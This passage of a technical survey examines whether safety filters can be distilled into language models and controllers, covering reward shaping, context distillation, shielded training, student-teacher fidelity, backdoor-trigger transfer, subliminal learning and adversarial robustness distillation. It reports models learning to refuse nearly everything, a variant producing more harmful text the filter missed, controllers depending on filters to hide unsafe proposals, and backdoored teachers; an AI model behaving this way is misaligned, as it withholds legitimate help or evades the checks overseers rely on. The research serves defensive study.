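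The full reward made all four systems less harmful, with little or no loss of helpfulness. The scores also moved toward the extremes, as intended. On jailbreak prompts, the share of the 7B model's answers that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

When the smallest model trained on the filter score only, it learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Ball and Haupt attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but the choice of filter matters too. The 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 when they trained it with ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller filter. Refusing is probably an easy way to get an extreme score, because a refusal looks safe whatever the question was.

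Another variant shows how much the method depends on the filter. When a classifier judged a prompt unsafe, this variant rewarded answers for scoring as *unsafe* as possible, on the theory that the filter would catch them easily. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit harmful text, some of which the filter missed. Harmfulness rose in three of the four systems, for example from 0.14 to 0.27 for the 14B model.

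Ball and Haupt mainly compare their trained models with the same models before training, so their results don't show how Boundary Guidance compares with training a model simply to avoid the filter. They warn that the method could increase harm where the filter is confidently wrong. In the running example, if the filter gave the 20 missed drafts very low scores, those drafts would earn nearly the maximum safety reward.

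### Distilling a model that has the policy in its prompt

Context distillation uses a teacher with a written safety policy c in its prompt and needs no filter. The older version trains the student on texts from the teacher or from a fixed data set. The student therefore isn't trained to continue its own text, which it has to do at deployment, even after a bad start.

The on-policy version from Ye and colleagues closes this gap by training on answers that the student writes without the policy. At each position in an answer, the training program measures the KL divergence between the student's next-token probabilities and those of the teacher, using only the student's most likely tokens to save computation. It then averages these values over the answer and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the result. The loss, averaged over prompts, is

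L = E_{y∼q} [ (1/|y|) · Σᵢ KL( q(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ) ]

Suppose the student starts to answer a dangerous question with "Sure, first you". A teacher given the policy may assign a high probability to words that break off the answer, which teaches the student to recover from its bad start. Texts written by the teacher would rarely contain such a start, so a student trained only on them would get little practice at recovering.

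The loss also depends on the order of q and p. In the earlier example, where the teacher gave a probability of 0.9 and the student gave 0.99, the loss was about 0.14. With the student's distribution first, as here, it is only about 0.07. This order penalises a student less for concentrating on the teacher's most probable option and dropping the rest. That is useful if the student is too small to copy everything, but it makes the student's probabilities a less exact record of the teacher's confidence.

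Ye and colleagues tested the method on a task they call safety, classifying text, mostly as hateful or not. This task doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the student is closer to a second filter than to a model with built-in safety. The table gives accuracy on 500 test examples. The teacher is the same model with the safety prompt.

| Model | No prompt | Teacher | Student, older method | Student, on-policy |
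|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

All the students were more accurate than their teachers, which means they were not faithful copies. The on-policy student of Llama-3.2-3B was right 13.6 percentage points more often than its teacher, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.6% of the examples. To explain similar results on mathematics and games, Ye and colleagues suggest that the student benefits from training examples that the prompted model never had.

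The on-policy method's advantage over the older one was small on this task and disappeared for the 3B model. It was clearer on medical questions, which were outside the training data. There, a 3B Qwen model trained on-policy with the safety prompt roughly kept its original accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than one trained with the older method.

The teacher also has to stay fixed. When one model served as both teacher and student, so that the teacher changed during training, accuracy on the medical task was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% when the teacher was frozen. Training also sometimes became unstable.

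The teacher supplies only next-token probabilities, so this method does not copy a filter's scores or threshold, even if the teacher's prompt contains the same written rules as the filter.

### Training while a filter corrects the actions

Robotics researchers often train a controller, the network that picks a robot's actions, with a safety filter already in place. The filter replaces unsafe actions, whereas a chatbot's filter would block them. When the robot is in situation s and the controller proposes action a, the robot carries out the action φ(s, a). This is a itself if a is safe, and otherwise a safe substitute, usually the one closest to a. A *shield* is a similar device for robots or programs that choose from a fixed list of actions, and it removes the unsafe options before the controller chooses.

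In each round of training, the controller proposes an action a in state s, the robot carries out the filtered action φ(s, a), and the controller receives the reward r(s, φ(s, a)). *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this arrangement can completely separate learning the task from staying safe. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every action that could take the robot to a state where it can no longer avoid failure and leaves all other actions unchanged.

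Under that assumption, the robot never fails during training, and learning algorithms that normally converge still converge. A controller that is optimal with the filter performs as well as the best controller that never fails, provided the same filter stays on at deployment, so the controller doesn't need to learn anything about safety.

Real filters are not perfect, but Oh and colleagues got similar results in simulation. They trained a small car on two driving tasks with a filter that simulated the consequences of each action before allowing it. The car committed no safety violations in any of the five training runs per task, and it earned at least as much reward as cars that had to learn the task and safety together. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of danger allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with the methods that had no filter.

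The filter has to be present during training as well as afterwards. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots competed to reach each other's end of a field. Controllers trained with a filter won 76.5% of their matches. Adding the same filter to controllers trained without it made them up to 22.4 percentage points safer, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. These controllers kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training cut one method's win rate from 68% to 46%.

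### Why the guarantee stops at the filter

The proof from Oh and colleagues covers the corrected action φ(s, a), but not the proposal a. During training, an unsafe proposal and its safe substitute lead to the same movement and the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one. With the filter on, a controller that always proposes safe actions can be optimal, and so can one that steers at the wall whenever the filter would correct it.

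The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose a developer trains it with a filter in place and rewards only the text that reaches the user. A harmful draft that the filter replaces with a refusal then gets the same reward as a refusal the model writes itself, so the reward would not train the model to stop writing harmful drafts.

A penalty for needing correction gives the controller such a reason. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with the reward

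r − α · ‖a − φ(s, a)‖²

The second term grows with the square of the distance between the proposed action and the corrected one, and α sets its weight. They then tested each controller with and without the filter. The highest possible reward was 250.

| Penalty weight α | Reward with filter | Reward without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

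The four controllers looked nearly the same with the filter on, but without it the two with the weaker penalties could barely fly the course. So testing a controller with its filter on can't show how much it depends on the filter.

Every controller broke the limits on position, speed or angle once the filter was removed, though none had with it on. Stronger penalties led to fewer violations, and the two controllers with stronger penalties kept their reward. So if a model with distilled safety still performs normally after its filter is removed, that is not evidence that it has learned to stay safe without it.

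How the filter is removed also matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained programs to move around six small grid worlds while avoiding traps or other robots that they couldn't always see. The filter, called a shield, had information about which moves were possible in each world, but not about how likely each outcome was. In some runs the researchers turned the shield off after 1,000 episodes and let the program keep learning. The table gives the average number of violations in 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode.

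| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was switched off suddenly, the programs still had about half as many violations as those that had never had a shield. Phasing it out worked far better. At each step, the shield was active with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. When it was inactive, an unsafe choice had its real consequences and reduced the program's reward, so the program could learn to avoid such choices while the shield still prevented most accidents. Programs trained this way had a safety record close to the shield's own, but the tests used the same six worlds as the training, so they don't show what would happen in a new one.

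There is also a case where a filter used only in training was enough for a real robot. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, describe the safe region with a function h, which is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge. For an obstacle, h could be the distance to it. The filter then enforces the rule

rate of change of h ≥ −k · h

With k equal to 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, but must slow to half a metre per second by the time it is half a metre away. During training in simulation, the filter corrects any proposal that breaks the rule, and an extra reward favours proposals that need no correction.

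Yang and colleagues then ran the trained controller without the filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Their mathematical guarantee applies to controllers that obey the rule at every step. Experiments have to test whether the trained network does so without the filter, and the robot's success in these tests doesn't settle that for other situations.

These robots' filters could work from a fairly exact description of the danger, such as the distance to an obstacle, so a controller that never needed correction was very likely safe. A language model's filter has only a learned score, so a student could go through training without ever being blocked and still write the kind of harmful answer that the filter misses.

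## Does a student follow its teacher on inputs it was not trained on?

Distillation compares the student with its teacher on some particular collection of inputs and adjusts the student to reduce the differences there. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, writes the general objective as

minimise over S: E_{x∼D} [ d( φ(T, x), φ(S, x) ) ]

Here T is the teacher, S is the student, D is the distribution of training inputs, and φ is whatever the training program records about a model's behaviour, such as a probability or a written answer. The function d measures how far apart two records are. The average covers only inputs from D and only the behaviour that φ includes.

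Wang therefore calls distillation a "lossy projection". A ball and a tin can cast the same round shadow when the light is directly overhead, so matching the shadow does not guarantee matching the shape. Let Φ(M, x) list everything that matters about how a model M behaves on input x, and let P_A keep only the items that training observes. Distillation aims for

P_A Φ(S, x) ≈ P_A Φ(T, x), for x from D

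which does not imply that Φ(S, x) ≈ Φ(T, x). To measure what is missing in some capability c, Wang proposes comparing the two models on a "stress distribution" D_c, made up of inputs on which that capability matters:

Δ_c = E_{x∼D_c} [ d_c( φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x) ) ]

For a student that has to refuse harmful requests, the suggested inputs include unsafe requests near the boundary, difficult harmless requests, and jailbreaks in several languages.

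Suppose a filter blocks questions about making poisonous gas, and in the training data every blocked question contains the word "gas" and no passed question does. A student that has learned to detect the topic and one that has learned to detect the word both have a loss of zero. They differ only when someone describes the gas without using the word, or asks about a gas bill. Since the loss is the same for both, which student training produces depends on what the model learned before distillation and on how the training algorithm searches.

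Training also does little to make the student match the teacher on inputs that are rare in D. If one training prompt in 1,000 is in Swahili, and the student differs from the teacher so much on those prompts that the average KL divergence is 2, they add only 0.002 to the overall loss.

### Students that could match their teachers and did not

More varied training inputs should help a student follow its teacher, and Stanton and colleagues tested how much, mainly with image classifiers. In many of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible.

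With a very small network and handwritten digits, a distilled student given enough examples agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the researchers tried many ways of varying the training images, and the best led to 86% agreement. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much, which suggests that much of the agreement came from student and teacher both being right.

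Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations for why a student disagrees with its teacher. The training inputs might not be enough to determine the teacher's function, which is the problem Wang describes, or training might fail to find the matching weights. Extra inputs raised agreement slightly on test images but lowered it on training images. With the heaviest image alterations, a student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only about 60% of the images it was training on. Longer training helped little. For one smaller network, agreement on the training data rose from 79% after 300 passes to 83% after 5,000.

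In another experiment, the student started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. This shows that a good solution existed, but training could not reach it when the starting weights were too far from the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues conclude that this optimization problem is the main cause of low fidelity.

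A chat model that learns from a separate classifier probably starts far from it too, since the two have different outputs and usually different weights. The percentages may not be the same for a chat model, because it has already learned a lot before distillation, while these image networks started from scratch.

### Agreement and performance

Stanton and colleagues also found that a student could become more accurate while agreeing less with its teacher. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, 2025) found that this depends on how much data the student has. They trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's probabilities and one on the correct labels. With a tenth of the teacher's data, the distilled student classified 61% of the 100-category photographs correctly, and the student trained on labels 35%. With all the data, the scores were 77%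 and 74%.

Across data sizes, distillation helped most where it most increased agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. Giving students only the teacher's top answer instead of its full set of probabilities reduced the benefit. This suggests that, for kinds of harm with few examples, training on a filter's scores would work better than training on its verdicts. Language may work differently, because distillation on language tasks often made the student's internal features less like the teacher's than ordinary training did, while on image tasks it made them more alike.

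Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation improved the smallest models by up to 10% on average and the 7-billion-parameter models by about 1.3%. But students that performed better did not reliably agree more with their teachers. The correlation between performance and agreement was clearly negative on two of six arithmetic tests (−0.63 and −0.37) and weak on most other tests. The overlap between the student's and teacher's written reasoning did not correlate significantly with performance on any test.

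A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a student follows its filter. The student might pass a refusal benchmark by responding to different features of a request than the filter does, and the difference would show up only on new kinds of requests.

### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) directly compares how well students agree with their teachers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The teachers were trained to avoid shortcuts, which rely on features that go with the right answer in the training data but not in general. One task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a typical shortcut is to answer yes when the two share many words.

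Students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar test data but often diverged widely on data chosen to make shortcuts fail. The smallest students were an exception and agreed with their teachers more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Students also tended to rely on shortcuts more than their teachers did. A bigger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest students, one step up in teacher size increased the gap between familiar and unfamiliar test scores from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Agreement was highest when teacher and student were similar in size.

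Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, also report that the performance gap between teacher and student is substantially larger on out-of-distribution inputs, though they tabulate only the students' scores. They distilled a small DeBERTa model and a small Qwen2.5 model, using larger models from the same families as teachers. The four tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, labelling names, and classifying opinions as positive or negative. Each task had one in-distribution test set and two out-of-distribution ones.

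How much the student's score dropped on new kinds of input depended heavily on the task. After standard distillation, the DeBERTa student scored 70.6 out of 100 on questions about a passage like those in its training data, but 28.2 on real questions from Google searches. When it classified opinions in reviews, its score fell only from 92.7 on film reviews to 91.4 on business reviews.

Kannangara and Dutta propose two causes. The student learns shortcuts from the distillation data, and standard distillation makes it copy the teacher equally closely on every example, including those where the teacher itself is using a shortcut. Their remedy is to rewrite each training example several times, changing the style or word order but not the correct answer, and to see whether the teacher changes its mind. For example i, let D_i be the average disagreement between the teacher's predictions on all pairs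 of versions. The example's weight in the distillation loss is then

w_i = exp( −D_i / τ )

where τ here is a temperature, which controls how fast the weight falls, and not a filter's threshold. With τ = 1, an example with D_i = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.90, and one with D_i = 0.7 gets 0.50. The training program rescales the weights so that they average one in each batch. The student also trains on the correct labels, which matter relatively more where the teacher is inconsistent.

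This method, called invariance-weighted distillation, raised average scores on unfamiliar inputs by 4.34 points for sentence pairs and 14.94 points for questions, compared with standard distillation. The scores in the table are averages over both students. The middle two columns show the scores when the students trained on all the rewrites with equal weights.

| Task | Standard: familiar | Standard: unfamiliar | Rewrites only: familiar | Rewrites only: unfamiliar | Weighted: familiar | Weighted: unfamiliar |
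|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 82.0 | 65.1 | 83.9 | 67.7 | 83.9 | 69.5 |
| Questions | 73.1 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 45.7 | 50.1 | 46.2 |
| Names | 80.2 | 52.3 | 81.2 | 51.7 | 81.0 | 52.8 |
| Opinions | 93.1 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 81.8 | 91.4 | 85.1 |

The rewrites produced most of the improvement, accounting for 14.48 of the 14.94 points on questions and 2.60 of the 4.34 points on sentence pairs. But they also lowered scores on familiar questions by more than 20 points. Kannangara and Dutta think this is because the rewrites moved the training data away from the familiar test set.

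The same idea could apply to a safety filter. Llama Guard 3 flagged most of Karne's blunt requests but few of the indirect versions, so its verdicts on different versions of one request would often conflict. Weighting would train the student less on the filter's verdicts and more on the correct label for that request. But this requires correct labels from another source, and it does not catch consistent errors. If the filter passes every version of a harmful request, D_i is zero and its wrong verdict gets full weight.

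### Refusals that depend on a rare trigger

Distilling a filter's decisions is also difficult because it blocks very little ordinary traffic. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest that rare or context-dependent behaviour gets less supervision during distillation than common patterns, and that a small student may favour the common patterns because its capacity is limited. The student can then become less truthful or make worse moral judgements while still predicting text about as well as before.

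*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case by giving teachers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of the time when the trigger was present and answered normally otherwise. Two of the four triggers were random numbers, one was the invented word "BadMagic", and one combined the common words "name", "difference" and "many".

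The students were Qwen and Gemma models the same size as their teachers or smaller. They trained on 3,000 sequences of numbers or 3,000 general-knowledge questions, with no examples of the backdoor. Some trained on text the teacher wrote, and others learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

Students that trained on the text refused 1.72% of prompts with a trigger, averaged over all the conditions. The models had refused 2.19% before distillation, so training on the text did not pass on the teacher's refusals. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused 20.47%. The table shows refusal rates after training on the general-knowledge questions.

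| Student | Common-word trigger: before distillation | Common-word trigger: text | Common-word trigger: probabilities | "BadMagic": probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5% |

Sampled text contains only the words the teacher produced, while the teacher's probabilities also include how likely it was to produce others. Suppose that without the trigger a teacher refuses with a probability of one in 100,000. A set of 3,000 answers would then have a 97% chance of containing no refusals, but a student trained to match the probabilities could still learn from the slightly raised chance of a refusal. The common-word trigger probably transferred best because its parts occur in ordinary questions, so the training data covered some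 of the conditions that set off the refusal.

A filter also changes the system's behaviour only under rare conditions. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, so 3,000 of its outputs on ordinary prompts would contain one or two refusals on average. A student trained on those outputs would have almost nothing to learn the filter's rule from.

The comparison is weak in other ways. A developer who distils a filter can include thousands of harmful prompts, as in the experiments on multilingual refusals discussed later, whereas Mansurov and colleagues deliberately left the trigger out. Harmful requests also share features that a language model may already recognize, while "BadMagic" is an arbitrary trigger. A filter may not be able to pass on its behavior through probabilities, because a separate classifier has no next-token probabilities to copy. Mansurov and colleagues also used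 small models and trained most of them only once.

Students did pick up other things from the teachers' text. When the teachers had trained on test questions from GPQA, students trained on their answers to the general-knowledge questions gained an average of 4.8 points on a subset of GPQA, and students trained on their number sequences gained an average of 3.2. Part of the 3.2-point gain may be unrelated to the teachers' training on GPQA, because one student gained 2.0 points from an ordinary teacher's number sequences, compared with 3.5 from those of a teacher trained on the test questions.

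A related effect is subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which a teacher with a system prompt to love cats continues sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers can then show the same preference when asked about animals. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that they need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

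Distillation can change a student's behaviour on inputs far from its training data, even though the loss does not control the change. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad trait leaves traces throughout the teacher's output, while a conditional trait leaves few unless its condition is met. If so, a student might learn a general tendency to refuse more easily than the filter's exact rule for when to refuse, and so refuse some harmless requests.

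### When the student does better than its teacher

A student can disagree with its teacher and be right. Wang makes this point about students that refuse fewer harmless requests than their teachers did, and Cheng and colleagues found unfamiliar inputs on which the student was right and the teacher was wrong. Ye and colleagues' students also classified text more accurately than the prompted models that taught them.

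Distillation can help on new inputs even when it does not help on familiar ones. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studies distillation during a language model's initial training. In one experiment, a student with a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher was 0.3% worse than a student without a teacher at predicting text like its training data, but 1.6% better on text from elsewhere. This comparison does not show that the student outdid its teacher.

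A student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it has information the teacher lacked. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that students scored slightly higher than their teachers when trained on more data than the teachers had, but with that much data, training on correct labels worked better than distillation. Stanton and colleagues found that when distillation data were limited, students outperformed teachers with the same architecture, which was possible only because the students did not copy them exactly.

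*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) states this trade-off as a theorem. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data of the same kind. If the student's training process is close to the teacher's, as measured by a KL divergence, the student's expected gap is also close to the teacher's. So when the teacher's gap is large, the student can have a much smaller one only if its training process differs more from the teacher's.

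An example from particle physics suggests that distillation can reduce a student's mistakes overall while still passing on some of the teacher's. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distils classifiers that identify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of models, cutting the divergence between them by more than half on average. It removed many more mistakes than it added. But on the jets where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

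Distilling a safety filter into a model could also make the model worse at recognizing harmful requests that it already recognizes better than the filter does. The model's average accuracy might still improve, but an attacker can look for the requests on which the model got worse.

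## Does resistance to attack pass from teacher to student?

A student can agree with its filter on nearly every prompt and still be easy to beat, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Most research on how distillation affects resistance to attack uses image classifiers. The attacker makes an adversarial example by changing a picture's pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier mistakes one object for another, such as a car for a cat. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter them.

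### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed that distillation could itself make a network harder to attack. The student has the same architecture as the teacher. The teacher trains with its raw scores divided by a high temperature, then labels the training images with its probabilities. The student trains on those probabilities at the same temperature, which is reset to 1 when the student is in use.

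They expected this to make the student's output change more gradually as the image changes. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how much a change to each pixel would raise the probability of the wrong answer. When the output changes more gradually, the gradient is smaller and gives these attacks a weaker signal. With T = 100, the success rate of one such attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

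Defensive distillation was soon broken. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and made the distilled network give the wrong answer they chose on 96.4% of digit images. They then designed three stronger attacks, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which succeeded on every image.

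The older attacks had failed because of rounding. A network that trains at T = 100 and runs at T = 1 learns raw scores about 100 times larger than usual. Suppose the right class normally leads another class by 5 points. The other class then gets a probability of about e⁻⁵ (0.7%), and an attack can compute which pixel changes raise it. After defensive distillation, the lead is about 500 points, and e⁻⁵⁰⁰ is so small that the computer stores it as zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist close by. With the strongest attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network.

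They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples for an undefended network and tried them on the distilled one. All the examples that fooled the first network with high enough confidence also fooled the second. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence attack the defended network directly with a strong method and show that high-confidence examples made for an undefended network don't transfer to it.

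The same applies to a language model with distilled safety. Even if the student refuses every jailbreak that once beat the filter, developers still have to search for new jailbreaks against the student itself, because the old ones exploit weaknesses in a different system.

### Distilling from a robust teacher

The teacher in defensive distillation was an ordinary network with no resistance to attack. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) confirmed that such teachers produce vulnerable students. Their ordinary teacher classified 94.75% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but under attack both it and its students classified none correctly.

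They then tried teachers that had gone through adversarial training, the standard way to make a classifier robust. It solves

minimise over q: E [ max over δ of loss( q(· | x + δ), y ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where q is the network, x an image, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. For each image, the training program first looks for the change that hurts the network most, usually by taking many small steps along the gradient. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. A common limit ε is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

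When students learned from these robust teachers on unaltered images only, their robustness varied widely. One student had 38.21% accuracy under attack, close to its teacher's 44.46%. Another had 5.46%, although its teacher had 45.75%. The second student classified 92.49% of unaltered images correctly, compared with its teacher's 84.41%, so it had learned a different way to classify them.

Adversarially robust distillation, Goldblum and colleagues' own method, adds the attack to the distillation loss. In its simplest form, with p for the teacher, the two objectives are:

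ordinary distillation: minimise KL( p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) )

robust distillation: minimise KL( p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x + δ) )

The program chooses δ to make the current student misclassify the image. Training then pushes the student's answer on the altered image toward the teacher's answer on the original. A fuller version adds an ordinary classification loss on the original image, but Goldblum and colleagues left that loss out of most experiments.

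The size of the push has a simple formula. The KL divergence equals Σ p log p − Σ p log q, and the first sum does not depend on the student. Differentiating the second with respect to the student's raw score for class i gives

q(i | x + δ) − p(i | x)

which is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Say the teacher gives a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attacked student gives 0.4 and 0.6. Training then raises the student's score for "cat" and lowers the one for "dog", each with a strength of 0.5. The push ends when the student also reaches 0.9, where "cat" leads by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. With the plain label "cat", it would continue however large the lead became. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove this difference formally and suggest that it makes training smoother.

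With robust distillation, the student that had scored 38.21% reached 50.22%, higher than its teacher's score. Melis and colleagues ran an even clearer comparison on CIFAR-10, using students with the same architecture as their teacher. RSLAD, a variant from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021), trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on both the unaltered and altered image. The attack in the table is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with ε = 8/255.

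| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Student, unaltered images only | 81.32% | 0.52% |
| Student, robust distillation | 77.08% | 41.64% |
| Student, RSLAD | 76.47% | 42.38% |

A developer who tested only on unaltered images would pick the student that fails almost completely under attack. The two studies used different networks, settings and attacks, so it isn't clear why training on unaltered images worked so much better for one of Goldblum and colleagues' students. Training on unaltered images can evidently pass robustness from teacher to student, but not reliably.

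The student's robustness also depends on which version of the image the teacher labels. Some methods use the teacher's labels for the altered image, so they depend on the teacher's own resistance to the attack. RSLAD uses only the teacher's labels for the original image. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that, for this reason, students trained with RSLAD keep some robustness even when the teacher is an ordinary network.

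### When the more robust teacher is the worse one

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* reported that a more robust teacher helps the student only up to a point, after which the student gets worse. This effect is now known as robust saturation. The usual explanation was that the teacher had become too large for the student to imitate.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested this with robust teachers from a public collection. They call a teacher effective if its students, on average over recent distillation methods, are more robust than a network trained without a teacher. That network scored 46.5% under AutoAttack. The table shows two effective teachers, then two ineffective ones, all distilled with RSLAD into the same small network. Each teacher is named after the first author of the paper that introduced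 it.

| Teacher | Layers, width | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student's fall from its peak | Transferable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 34, 10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 points | 98% |
| Rebuffi | 70, 16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 points | 68% |
| Gowal | 28, 10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 points | 15% |
| Bartoldson | 94, 16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 points | 20% |

The most robust teacher produced a worse student than the least robust teacher did. The Gowal teacher is the smallest of the four and its student did worst, so teacher size doesn't explain this result.

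The fifth column measures robust overfitting, in which a student's accuracy on attacked test images rises during training, then falls while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The last column gives the measure Lee and Chung consider most important. They alter a training image to attack the student, then show the altered image to the teacher. The attack counts as transferable if the teacher's answer is at least as close to the one it gives when the attack targets the teacher itself as to the one it gives for the original image.

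The ineffective teachers were nearly certain of their answers even on images that fooled the student. Lee and Chung argue that such confident labels lose the benefit of soft labels and make the student's behaviour under attack depend too much on the particular training images. To test this, they mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into the Rebuffi teacher's probabilities, and the student became steadily less stable.

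Their remedy is to give each training image a weight equal to the entropy of the teacher's answer to the attacked version:

w = −Σᵢ p(i | x + δ) · log p(i | x + δ)

The weight is zero when the teacher assigns all its probability to one class and about 2.3 when it assigns equal probability to all ten. With the Bartoldson teacher, the weighted student scored 50.3% under attack, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method. With the Gowal teacher, the scores were 50.4% and 44.8%. The weights made almost no difference with a teacher that was already effective.

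### Examples the student cannot learn

The 2025 study shows which teachers fail but only partly explains why. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the failure to certain training images. They trained 60 networks of the same architecture, using six methods with ten random starts each, and looked for images that all 60 got wrong under attack. They call these images robustly unlearnable for that architecture. Out of 50,000 images, they found 5,217 for the small network in the table above and 1,559 for a much larger one.

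They explain the damage with a theorem about a simplified network. Some images contain a feature u, which the student can detect, and others contain only a feature v, which it can't. Every image also contains random noise. Two teachers both classify images with u well. One can also use v, while the other gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5 on images with only v.

On an image with v, the student starts near 0.5. If the teacher also answers 0.5, the push, which is the difference between their answers, is about zero, and the student harmlessly learns nothing from the image. If the teacher answers 0.99, the push is about 0.49, and the student can reduce it only by memorizing the noise in that image. An attacker can then fool the student by adding similar noise to other images. Lee and Chung prove that the student's error under attack stays at about one half or more with the confident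 teacher, even on new images containing u, but approaches zero with the unsure teacher. Confident labels on images the student can't learn therefore leave it vulnerable to attack even on images it can learn.

The theorem assumes a two-layer student that is completely blind to v. Real students don't fit this assumption exactly, but experiments on photographs support the explanation. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, the Gowal teacher's student got worse and the Chen teacher's student stayed stable. When they gave the unlearnable images random labels, an ordinary adversarially trained network showed the same decline as with correct labels, which suggests that it was only memorizing those images even when the labels were correct.

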